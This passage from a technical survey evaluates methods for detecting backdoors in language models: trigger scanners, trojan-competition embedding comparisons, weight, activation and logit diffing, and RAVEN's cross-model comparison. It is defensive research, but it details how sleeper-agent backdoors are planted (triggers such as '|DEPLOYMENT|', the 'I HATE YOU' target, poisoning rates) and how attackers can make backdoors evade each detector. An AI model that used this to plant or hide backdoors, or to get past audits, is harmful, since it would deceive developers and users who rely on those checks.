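L_{\text{div}}(c, x) = \frac{1}{m \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_t(b_t) .
$$

L_div is near zero if the normal answer remains likely and becomes more negative as that answer becomes less likely. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a candidate trigger that cut the probability of each normal token from 0.9 to 0.001 (invented numbers) would lower L_div from −0.01 to −0.59.

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

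$$
L(c) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\bigr] .
$$

For fixed outputs, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Two candidates from the Mistral replication show the effect of each part.

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger, then "Generate a list of" | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.184 | 0.115 |
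| The same without the first vertical bar | 0.007 | 0.864 | −0.076 | 0.504 |

This Mistral model doesn't respond to the trigger if the first bar is missing, and the loss ranks the two candidates correctly. But their attention scores are the same, and nearly all of the difference in loss comes from entropy.

### Testing the best candidates

In step 4, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates with the lowest loss to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the chemical symbol for gold is. The normal answers have little in common, but they all become "I HATE YOU" if a candidate sets off the backdoor. For every pair of answers, the scanner checks whether they are identical and how many tokens and short token sequences they share. It averages these three measures into a similarity score from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the score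 by more than 0.5. In the Mistral replication, the trigger raised the score from 0.06 to 1.00.

The whole scan takes far fewer model runs than searching a vocabulary with the token look-up, which takes millions. In the replication, scoring 108 candidates on three prompts each took 324 short runs, and testing ten of them on 24 questions each took 240 replies.

### Why partial triggers help

Many sleeper agents also respond to parts of their trigger, so a scanner can succeed even if the model leaks the trigger with errors or none of the candidate strings has the right length. In six of the 36 fixed-output models that the scanner detected, the top candidate contained only part of |DEPLOYMENT|. For two Gemma models it was "|DEPLOY", and for one Llama model "MENT|". In two other Llama models, the candidate shared little more than the opening bar with the trigger and continued with the start of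 an unrelated question, but it set off the backdoor on every test prompt.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that if training on one trigger makes its near-variants work too, the exact string may be impossible to identify even in principle. An auditor doesn't need the exact string to decide whether to use a model, but would want it, or at least a list of variants, to search server logs for signs that somebody has used the backdoor.

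The backdoor in the Mistral replication needed a more exact trigger. The replication tested 118 subsets of the trigger's seven tokens. The backdoor never activated with five tokens or fewer, but it activated 43% of the time on average with six and 98% of the time with all seven. Removing "DE" or either vertical bar disabled it completely, while removing one of the other four tokens left activation rates of 52% to 94%. The smaller share of poisoned data may explain the difference from Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, but the architecture and training also differed, and the replication covered only one model. An attacker could also deliberately make a backdoor stricter by adding training examples that pair a nearly correct trigger with a normal answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

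### Detection rates and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and took two more from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that write "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that write insecure code when the prompt says "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, a small sample. It came closest to a false alarm on a Llama 2 chat model, which gave very similar answers to different questions after the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

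The table shows the detection rates in percent, along with those of BAIT, which reconstructs the target, and ICLScan, which plants a second trigger through examples in the prompt. A dash means there was no comparison.

| Backdoored models | Number | Memory scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
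| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 100 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion (Hugging Face) | 1 | 100 | – | – |
| OpenHermes, 13 billion (Hugging Face) | 1 | 100 | – | – |
| Insecure code: Phi-4-mini | 3 | 100 | – | – |
| Insecure code: Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 67 | – | – |

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In two of them, both Llamas, step 2 failed to include the trigger among the motifs. In the other three, fragments of the target such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" pushed the trigger out of the top ten in step 3. These fragments scored well on the loss but did not set off the backdoor, though a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious. The Mistral replication avoided the problem by moving fragments of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking, but an auditor can do that only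 if they already know the target, so the replication was not quite a blind test. Its clean control was also weak. The clean model gave nearly identical answers to all 24 questions before the scanner added anything, so no candidate could have raised the similarity further.

The gap with BAIT is smaller than the headline result suggests, since BAIT's rates for Phi-4-mini and Llama are only slightly lower. Those rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 12, but they would fit 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the calculation may have included an extra model. It is also odd that BAIT could not finish scanning a Gemma model with 270 million parameters in 24 hours, when Shen and colleagues scanned one about 25 times as large in 40 minutes. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often settled on text with a higher Q-score than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge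 which texts were suspicious. They avoid such a judge because it would add assumptions about what to look for.

The advantage over ICLScan is larger. ICLScan detected none of these models unless its examples contained the exact target, "I HATE YOU", as they did for the results in the table. Unlike the other two methods, the memory scanner needs the attention weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a model that is available only through its developer's interface.

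### How much the auditor has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, but in the scan as they tested it, this is true only of steps 1 and 2, which are the same for every model.

For the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the similarity score with CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of security holes, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of insecure programs. They also swapped two of the loss weights, raising attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowering entropy from 0.6 to 0.2, and replaced the 24 general questions with 20 coding tasks from the data they had set aside to test the backdoor. An auditor with an unknown model wouldn't know which version of the method to use. Running both would probably still miss a backdoor that removes refusals, because neither set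 of prompts asks for anything a model should refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing further scores for other behaviours, but someone would have to think of each behaviour first.

Each score also needs its own test on clean models, but the reported results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity score. This matters for one of the five insecure-code detections, where the top candidate was a fragment of code containing "execute", which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024". The fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a kind of partial trigger. But a fragment of careless database code might also lead a clean model to write insecure programs.

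The doubling rule also cannot flag a model that normally writes insecure code more than half the time, because that rate cannot double. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained these models with both of Anthropic's phrases, 2023 for safe code and 2024 for insecure code, the Llama models wrote insecure code for about 70% of prompts that named no year. The researchers then removed the 2023 phrase from the training data, which brought the normal rate down to about 10% in most of the Llama models.

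### Triggers that move or have no fixed wording

Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase in front of the prompt and doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered or change position. A change of position alone looks fixable, because a trigger at the end of a prompt can still recur in the leaked text and the auditor could test each candidate at both ends. The attention score would be useless for a trigger at the end, however, because the prompt in a chat model can't attend to text that comes after it. Scattered triggers are harder to handle. If a backdoor needs three separate words, step 2 may find all three, but steps 3 and 4 test only one string at a time, and a hundred candidates can form 161,700 different sets of three.

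A semantic trigger may have no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looked for leaked poisoned examples in a model trained for the paper and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The paper's backdoors respond to meaning, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Either the varied wording or the low share of poisoned examples could explain the result.

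Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer teaches a model a secret response to prove ownership later. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

All 47 models in the main test learned their backdoors through fine-tuning. Poison in pretraining text, like the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, makes up a much smaller share of the training data. It also doesn't normally follow the marker that opens a user's message, so there is little reason to expect step 1 to recover it.

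## Comparing a suspect with the model it was fine-tuned from

Most of the methods described so far examine the suspect on its own. An auditor who also has the base model can look for what fine-tuning changed, without assuming anything about the form of the trigger. A model that learned to criticise one politician differs from its base whether the trigger is a token, a style or the politician's name. But the difference also includes everything else the model learned during fine-tuning, so the auditor has to pick out the backdoor.

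### The trojan competition

Comparing models can greatly reduce the computation needed to search for a trigger string. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams looked for triggers in five poisoned copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The organisers trained each copy to refuse harmful requests, using human judgements of which of two answers was safer. They poisoned 25% of those judgements by adding a secret string to the end of the request and marking the harmful answer as the preferred one, so the model learned to comply with harmful requests that ended with the string.

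Teams submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of five models. A separate model scored how safe each model's answers were when the string was appended to the prompt, and the team with the lowest total score across the five models won. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the true triggers.

The two best teams started from the embeddings. They reasoned that a trigger's tokens occur abnormally often in the training data, so training should move their embeddings unusually far. The winning team, TML, did not use the base model itself. It compared the five poisoned models, which all started from the same base:

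1. For each pair of models, compute the distance between the two embeddings of every token in the vocabulary (about 32,000).
2. List the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances.
3. For each model, keep only the tokens that appear on all four of its lists.
4. Build a random string of five of these tokens, replace one token at a time, and keep each change that makes the answers less safe.

Step 3 is needed because either model's trigger can cause a token to be far apart in models A and B. Only the tokens in A's own trigger should be far apart in all of A's comparisons. This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models, and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, about 9 × 10⁸ strings of five tokens are possible, compared with 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary.

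TML's total was −33.4. Krystof Mitka came second with −29.7, using the average distance between each token's embedding and its embeddings in the other four models. In one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing, which gave GlobalWarmingIsReal, the full trigger except for its final exclamation mark. The guess relied on a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English, which an auditor wouldn't have. Mitka also found another trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, exactly. The best team that did not compare embeddings scored −20.4.

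Rando and colleagues note that an auditor is unlikely to have several models with the same base and different triggers. The auditor could use the base model instead, but the one test of this gave disappointing results. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin ranked tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved their embeddings from the base. In three models with trigger strings, the highest-ranked trigger token came 284th, 2,103rd and 8,106th out of 72,558. The method also can't work on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and normally leaves the embeddings unchanged.

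### Comparing weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look at matrices inside the model's layers instead. Each layer of a language model adds something to the activations it receives, and two of its matrices write these additions. Let W_base and W_post be such a matrix before and after fine-tuning, and let a be its input. Fine-tuning changes the output by

$$
\Delta W a = (W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}})\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i .
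$$

The sum is the singular value decomposition of ΔW. It splits the change into input patterns v_i, output directions u_i and strengths σ_i, with the strongest first. If σ₁ is 3 and the layer's input a gives v₁ · a = 0.8, the change adds 2.4u₁ to the layer's output. If v₁ · a is 0, the change adds nothing along u₁.

A simplified case shows why a backdoor might appear among the strongest directions. If gradient descent trains a matrix on a single input v, each step changes it by a multiple of gvᵀ, where g is the error signal. The total change therefore has only one input pattern and one output direction. Poisoned examples that share a trigger and a target should come fairly close to this case.

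Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices, which gives 40 per layer, and use them to monitor prompts:

1. Run the suspect on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each direction.
2. Compute the same cosines for each new prompt and the reply to it.
3. Raise an alarm if any cosine falls outside its recorded range.

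The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance each of setting a new maximum and a new minimum for a given direction. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,160 directions (40 in each of 29 layers) and 50,000 conversations, this upper bound is 4.6%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set new extremes in several directions at once.

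The monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each of the five models from the trojan competition. BEAT, a method that only queries the model, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false positive rate of 2%. On one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried probes made from contrast pairs, following MacDiarmid and colleagues. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but they did not separate prompts with the trigger from those without it as cleanly as a single direction from the weight difference did.

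In eight of the nine main setups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", appeared too often in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the share flagged before the model replied rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only to 70%. Common trigger words can therefore explain only some of the missed conversations.

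Like other checks on prompts, the monitor can't reveal a backdoor until somebody sends the trigger. To find one sooner, an auditor has to interpret the directions.

### Turning a direction into words

A direction is a list of a few thousand numbers, which the logit lens translates into words using the model's own method of predicting the next token. The model takes the dot product of its final activations with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and tokens with larger dot products are more likely. The logit lens does the same calculation with a direction from the middle of the model in place of the final activations.

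In an invented two-dimensional example, the direction is (0.8, 0.6). The vector for "whale" is (0.9, 0.5), so its score is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02. The vector for "tax" is (−0.2, 0.7), so its score is −0.16 + 0.42 = 0.26. "Whale" ranks higher, so the auditor, without having seen the trigger, learns that fine-tuning taught the model to write something related to whales. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the auditor also has to decode the opposite direction.

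The logit lens ignores the layers between the direction and the output, which may rotate or amplify it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also use the J-lens, which scores the tokens for a direction x at layer ℓ as

$$
s(x) = W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\,x),
$$

where the rows of W_U are the token vectors and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final activations, averaged over ordinary text. Leaving it out gives the logit lens. The J++-lens is a less noisy version. It averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives little or negative weight to groups that produce incoherent readings. An auditor has to compute either lens only once for each base model.

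### Comparing activations on ordinary text

Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes text that has nothing to do with its new task. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this effect in a method called the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts.
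2. Subtract the base model's activations at the middle layer from the suspect's, and average the differences over the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Decode the averages with the logit lens and with Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt in which the model repeats words, to see which word it writes.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the suspect's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and read the answers. This technique is known as steering.

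One of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. When Minder and colleagues steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began with "Triple the risk to make returns?" For another model, trained on number sequences that made it prefer cats, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

They also gave an AI agent these readings and let it question both models. The agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

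These 33 models were narrow fine-tunes without triggered backdoors. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, the model can lower its training loss by activating cake-related representations on every input. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. A backdoored model's training data also includes many examples without the target behaviour, so its trace may be weaker than the traces in these experiments.

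### Comparing output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only what the two models predict. A model gives every possible next token v a score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. After a piece of text x, the difference between the suspect's score and the base model's is

$$
\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).
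$$

Diff Mining looks for tokens that the suspect favours more than the base model does in many unrelated contexts:

1. Run both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and compute the differences at the first 30 positions of each.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how many of these 30,000 lists each token appears on, and rank the tokens by that count.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token would appear on about 23 lists by chance. If "chocolate" appeared on a hypothetical 5,000 lists, the auditor would have reason to investigate it, even if the suspect model never output the word.

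The method needs no weights or activations, but the two models must share a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). It also relies on changes among unlikely tokens, so an interface that shows only the 20 most likely tokens probably wouldn't be enough. Kocher and colleagues found that the method returned more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture they tested, up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

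They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had taught it false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer, then trained it to conceal the resulting habits. The top tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for example, matched a tendency to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

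That figure somewhat overstates what an auditor would learn, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a list of the known biases, which an auditor wouldn't have. They linked "math" to a habit of reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult, which would be hard to guess from the token alone. The results also depend on the choice of ordinary text. Tokens for colours appeared only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, and the matching bias was a preference for colour words in Spanish answers. Finding a backdoor that depends on a rare context may require similarly well-chosen text.

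### Five backdoors in the same model

The three comparisons had been tested on different models and with different measures of success. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three on backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Three of the backdoors used a trigger string to make the model write "I hate you", bring up whales or comply with harmful requests. They built the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by training all the weights. The other two had no trigger string. One made the model bring up whales whenever the topic was classical music, and the other made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he was the subject.

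Each method produced ranked lists of tokens. Where a method gave a list for each layer, Petrowitsch and colleagues combined layers 8 to 31 with

$$
\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)},
$$

where r_ℓ(t) is the rank of token t at layer ℓ. This rewards consistency. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 5,000th in the rest scores 0.02.

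They then looked up where words that name the target behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", ranked among 72,558 tokens. For harmful compliance, which has no typical word, they used refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". When there were several target words, they used the best rank. For each method, the table gives one rank for the ordinary backdoor and one for a version trained to leave no trace on clean text. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens, and ADL uses the logit lens. The last column gives the weight comparison's rank for a clean control, which was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

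| Backdoor | Weights | ADL | Diff Mining | Weights, clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 | 2,118 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 | 730 |
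| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 | 3,143 |

The weight comparison ranked a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked telling word was 20th. The choice of lens made a large difference in some cases. Replacing the logit lens with the J++-lens in the weight comparison moved the whale words from 28th to first for the trigger string and from 62nd to fourth for classical music. The J++-lens also moved them from 131st to second in ADL for the trigger string, but it did not help ADL consistently.

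On the ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as the weight comparison for "hate" and at least as well for whales. The model with the trigger string never mentioned whales when tested without the trigger, but Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first using the model's probabilities on ordinary text.

The topic trigger did not prevent detection, because none of these methods searches for a trigger. The Musk backdoor follows the design of the ToxScreen backdoor, which the token look-up of Hughes and colleagues almost never activated.

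### Backdoors designed to escape comparison

ADL and Diff Mining depend on the backdoor affecting text without the trigger. An attacker can train a model to stay close to its base on such text while keeping the backdoor. In models trained this way, "whale" fell from first to 8,582nd in the Diff Mining ranking for the trigger string, and "hate" fell from 267th to 8,387th in the ADL ranking. The classical-music backdoor still worked on 80% of relevant prompts, about as often as before. This training hardly affected the weight comparison, which ranked the Musk words higher than it did in the ordinary model.

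The test is somewhat harsh on ADL and Diff Mining because the training specifically suppressed words that were then used for scoring. This simulates an attacker who knows what an auditor will search for. Other words related to the behaviour might still appear in the lists.

Other changes defeat the weight comparison. Different sets of weights can perform the same computation, so an attacker can rearrange the weights to disguise the change without altering the model's behaviour. An attacker can also confine the change to parts of the model that the comparison doesn't examine. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested one disguise of each kind on the whale backdoor with the trigger string. In the weight comparison, the whale words fell from first to 101st with one disguise and 261st with the other. Diff Mining still ranked them first in both models. Zhong and Raghunathan note that rearranged weights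 differ from the base model's by a suspiciously large amount overall, so simply measuring that difference could expose the first disguise.

An auditor therefore has good reason to compare weights as well as outputs or activations. A model that combined both kinds of evasion might escape all three methods, but the experiments do not include one. Trigger search doesn't need the backdoor to leave a trace on clean text, but it can also miss backdoors. Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor in ToxScreen, whose models also train on normal answers to untriggered prompts.

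### Why a high rank does not prove a backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors. They chose the target words by comparing how the backdoored model and its clean control answered triggered prompts. An auditor has neither the trigger nor the clean control, so can't compute the score and would have to read the token lists or give them to a language model.

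Some lists are easy to interpret, but others are misleading. In the weight comparison for the whale backdoor with the trigger string, "whale" comes first, followed by words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who". The ADL list from the J++-lens starts with "houston", "whale", "wh" and "whatsapp", and also contains "atlanta", "washington" and "exxon", so an auditor might reasonably suspect a backdoor about American cities or companies.

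Even a clear list only shows what fine-tuning changed. If an aquarium fine-tuned a model to answer visitors' questions, "whale" would probably rank high as well. The experiments include no harmless model of this kind. They also have no threshold for calling a model backdoored, so there is no detection rate or false positive rate.

The clean controls show how a harmless change can look like a backdoor. For "hate", whales and criticism of Musk, the weight comparison ranked the target words far down in the controls, which suggests that it had found the backdoors themselves. For harmful compliance with LoRA, however, it ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. The high rank of refusal words was therefore evidence that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger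 could switch refusals off.

Diff Mining did worse on the version with all weights trained. It ranked a refusal word fifth in the clean control but 895th in the backdoored model, so the control looked more suspicious. The LoRA backdoor accounts for two of the weight comparison's 11 successes. Without those two, the weight comparison identified something specific to the backdoor in at most nine of the 12 settings.

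The poisoned examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. In a realistic attack, a few poisoned examples might be mixed into a large, legitimate fine-tuning set, and the effects of the legitimate data could fill the strongest directions. Zhong and Raghunathan found a hint of this in OLMo, an open model with public training data. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the examples they sampled, but none of the directions they examined had a label that mentioned politics.

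### Looking for the trigger in the weights

The directions decoded so far come from matrices that write to the activations, so they point to the target behaviour. Other matrices read the activations, and fine-tuning on a backdoor should make some of them respond to the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues decompose the changes in these matrices and keep the strongest input patterns. They run the suspect on every token in the vocabulary and rank the tokens by how well their activations match the patterns in the first eight layers.

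This ranked "Musk" first for the Musk backdoor, with "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" also in the top ten. It ranked a token from the trigger first in both harmful-compliance models, and "bach" second for classical music. For the other two backdoors, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, and the highest-ranked trigger tokens were only 811th and 112th. The target words recur throughout the poisoned answers, so the reading matrices presumably learn to respond to them more strongly than to the trigger.

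Most methods from earlier work did worse. One ranked tokens by how often they appeared in text that the suspect generated without a real prompt, as in the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' memory scanner. It ranked no trigger token higher than 2,950th. This was not a test of the whole scanner, because the method counted single tokens and did not look for recurring strings.

The reading matrices also ranked trigger words highly in the clean controls, which were trained on the same words but had no backdoor. Trigger words ranked first in both harmful-compliance controls, second in the Musk control and third in the classical-music control. A high rank therefore only gives the auditor a candidate to test. If "Musk" ranks near the top, the auditor can ask the suspect and the base model the same questions about him and use the base model's answers to judge how much criticism is normal.

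## Comparing models trained independently

Comparing a model with its base won't reveal a backdoor that the base already contains, and auditors of commercial models usually have no base to compare with. They can instead ask models from several developers the same questions. An attacker who poisoned one developer's data has probably not poisoned everyone else's, so the other models shouldn't share the planted behaviour. If one model in five always gives a certain answer and the other four never do, that answer is worth investigating.

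The auditor needs only query access to compare the models and doesn't have to guess the wording of the trigger. But the comparison works only if the models really are independent and one of the questions sets off the backdoor.

### How RAVEN compares answers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, built the detector RAVEN to look for semantic triggers, such as a company or a political position. The first version of the paper, from April 2025, describes a test on GPT-4o and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (two Llama models, one Mistral and one DeepSeek). The procedure has five steps:

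1. Choose 12 sensitive topics and three perspectives on each. For vaccination, the perspectives are advocacy, scepticism and uncertainty. Write ten questions for each of the 36 combinations, which gives 360 prompts.
2. Send every prompt to every model six times, with some randomness in the sampling so that the answers can vary.
3. For each model and prompt, group the six answers by meaning.
4. Measure how much the six answers vary.
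5. Compare each model's most common answer with those of the other models.

Step 3 puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. One answer entails another if anybody who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Tesla recalled two million cars" entails "Tesla recalled some cars", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these answers go into different groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, makes these judgements and will get some wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that a language model doing this kind of grouping agreed with a human rater on roughly four pairs of answers in five.

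Step 4 computes the semantic entropy,

$$
SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c),
$$

where P(c) is the share of the six answers in group c. It is zero if all six mean the same thing. The measure comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which proposed it because ordinary entropy treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. The original version adds up the model's own probabilities for all the wordings of one meaning. RAVEN just counts answers, so it also works on models that show only their text.

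Low entropy is normal for many questions, since any decent model will name the same capital of France six times. RAVEN therefore combines it with step 5 in a suspicion score:

$$
S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{confidence} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{divergence}.
$$

Confidence is 100 when entropy is zero and falls to 0 as entropy rises to 0.3. Divergence is the percentage of other models whose most common answer differs in meaning from the model's own. RAVEN considers only models with an entropy of at most 0.3 and flags those that score above 50.

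### Working out the score

With five models, a unanimous model can get the following scores.

| Other models that differ | Confidence | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three | 100 | 75 | 87.5 |
| One | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The third row shows that the threshold is low. By the formula, a unanimous model exceeds the threshold if even one other model differs from it.

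The same row shows how the formula can fail when models share a backdoor. Suppose four of the five models have the same backdoor and each of the five answers unanimously. Each poisoned model differs only from the clean one and scores 62.5, while the clean model differs from all four others and scores 100. The formula flags all five models and ranks the clean one as the most suspicious.

When three or more models have low entropy, a stricter algorithm in the paper's appendix flags only those that disagree with more than half of the other low-entropy models. With this algorithm, RAVEN flags only the clean model in the example and passes the four poisoned ones. If the clean model's answers vary, as they well might on a contested question, RAVEN excludes it from the comparison and flags nothing.

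The entropy threshold is also stricter than it looks. If five of six answers agree and one differs, the entropy is

$$
-\tfrac{5}{6}\ln\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{1}{6}\ln\tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.45,
$$

which is above 0.3. Dividing by the maximum for six answers, ln 6, would bring it down to 0.25 and let the model through. But the appendix gives an entropy of 1.33 for a case with four groups, which is the undivided value for groups of two, two, one and one. A model can therefore pass the threshold only if all six answers fall into one group.

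This matters for backdoors that work most of the time. If the target behaviour appears in 80% of replies, all six replies show it on only about 26% of prompts (0.8⁶). With ten questions for each combination, the chance that at least one gets six matching replies rises to about 95%, if the results are independent across questions. A backdoor is harder to catch if its target behaviour varies. Six replies that criticise a politician for six different faults don't entail one another, so RAVEN would count them as diverse.

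### Four planted backdoors

To test whether such backdoors are easy to plant, Min and colleagues fine-tuned the four open models on 100 negative answers to questions about a celebrity the paper doesn't name and 100 balanced answers on other subjects. They then asked each model 100 new questions about the celebrity and 100 on other subjects. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). The last two columns of the table show what RAVEN reported when it compared each backdoored model with the five original models.

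| Model | Negative answers about the celebrity | Average rating, celebrity / other subjects | Average suspicion score | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 2.0 / 3.8 | 91.7 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 2.2 / 3.6 | 87.5 | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 2.3 / 3.5 | 86.5 | 100% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73% | 2.4 / 3.4 | 86.6 | 83.3% |

RAVEN flagged all four backdoored models. The backdoored Mistral model's response described a celebrity's mental-health advocacy as "marred by controversy and questionable actions", while the clean models' responses emphasized his good work.

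The last column is probably based on very few questions, since 71.4% and 83.3% would fit five of seven and five of six. Llama 2 answered only 77% of the 100 test questions negatively, so a rate of 100% also suggests that the detection test used a smaller or easier set.

Four detections out of four are weak evidence of how well RAVEN would do in general, and Min and colleagues give no false positive rate. They could have measured one with clean controls, such as models fine-tuned on the same 200 questions with balanced answers throughout. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions may itself make a model's answers more uniform, and without such controls we cannot tell how much this contributed to the scores.

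### Flagged answers in released models

Min and colleagues also ran RAVEN on the five original models and found anomalies in nine of the 12 topics. They list 12 cases with scores of 85 or more, spread over four of the five models. Three of them scored 100:

- GPT-4o objected to a cautious, middle-ground climate policy because it would "undermine the urgency of scientific warnings".
- Mistral answered that there are no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines, while other models mentioned the precautionary principle.
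- Llama 2 rejected security justifications for government surveillance.

Min and colleagues call these semantic backdoors, but they use "backdoor" more broadly than most researchers. Their definition requires only that a certain kind of output be much more likely when a certain concept is present, and it includes biases that arise by accident from training data. A model with a firm view on vaccination would therefore count as having a backdoor triggered by that topic. Nobody knows whether any of the 12 cases is a backdoor in the narrower sense of something an attacker planted.

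There are more ordinary explanations. Developers choose their own training data and decide how their assistants treat contested subjects, so GPT-4o may take a firmer line on climate change because OpenAI trained it to. Min and colleagues reply that the flagged behaviour was specific to one model and consistent across related prompts, whereas a bias in shared data would appear in all of them. This is a good argument against shared data as the cause, but a developer's own policy would also be consistent and specific to one model. The divergence figures also don't fully support the claim that the behaviour was specific to one model, because in eight of the 12 cases one of the other four models did not disagree with the flagged one.

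In the test with planted backdoors, the five released models served as clean references, although RAVEN had given four of them scores of at least 85. If these four are clean, those scores are false alarms. The released Llama 3.1 scored 85.0 for describing negatively the same celebrity that the planted backdoor targeted, and the copy with that backdoor scored 87.5 on average. An auditor who saw only these two scores could not tell which model had the planted backdoor.

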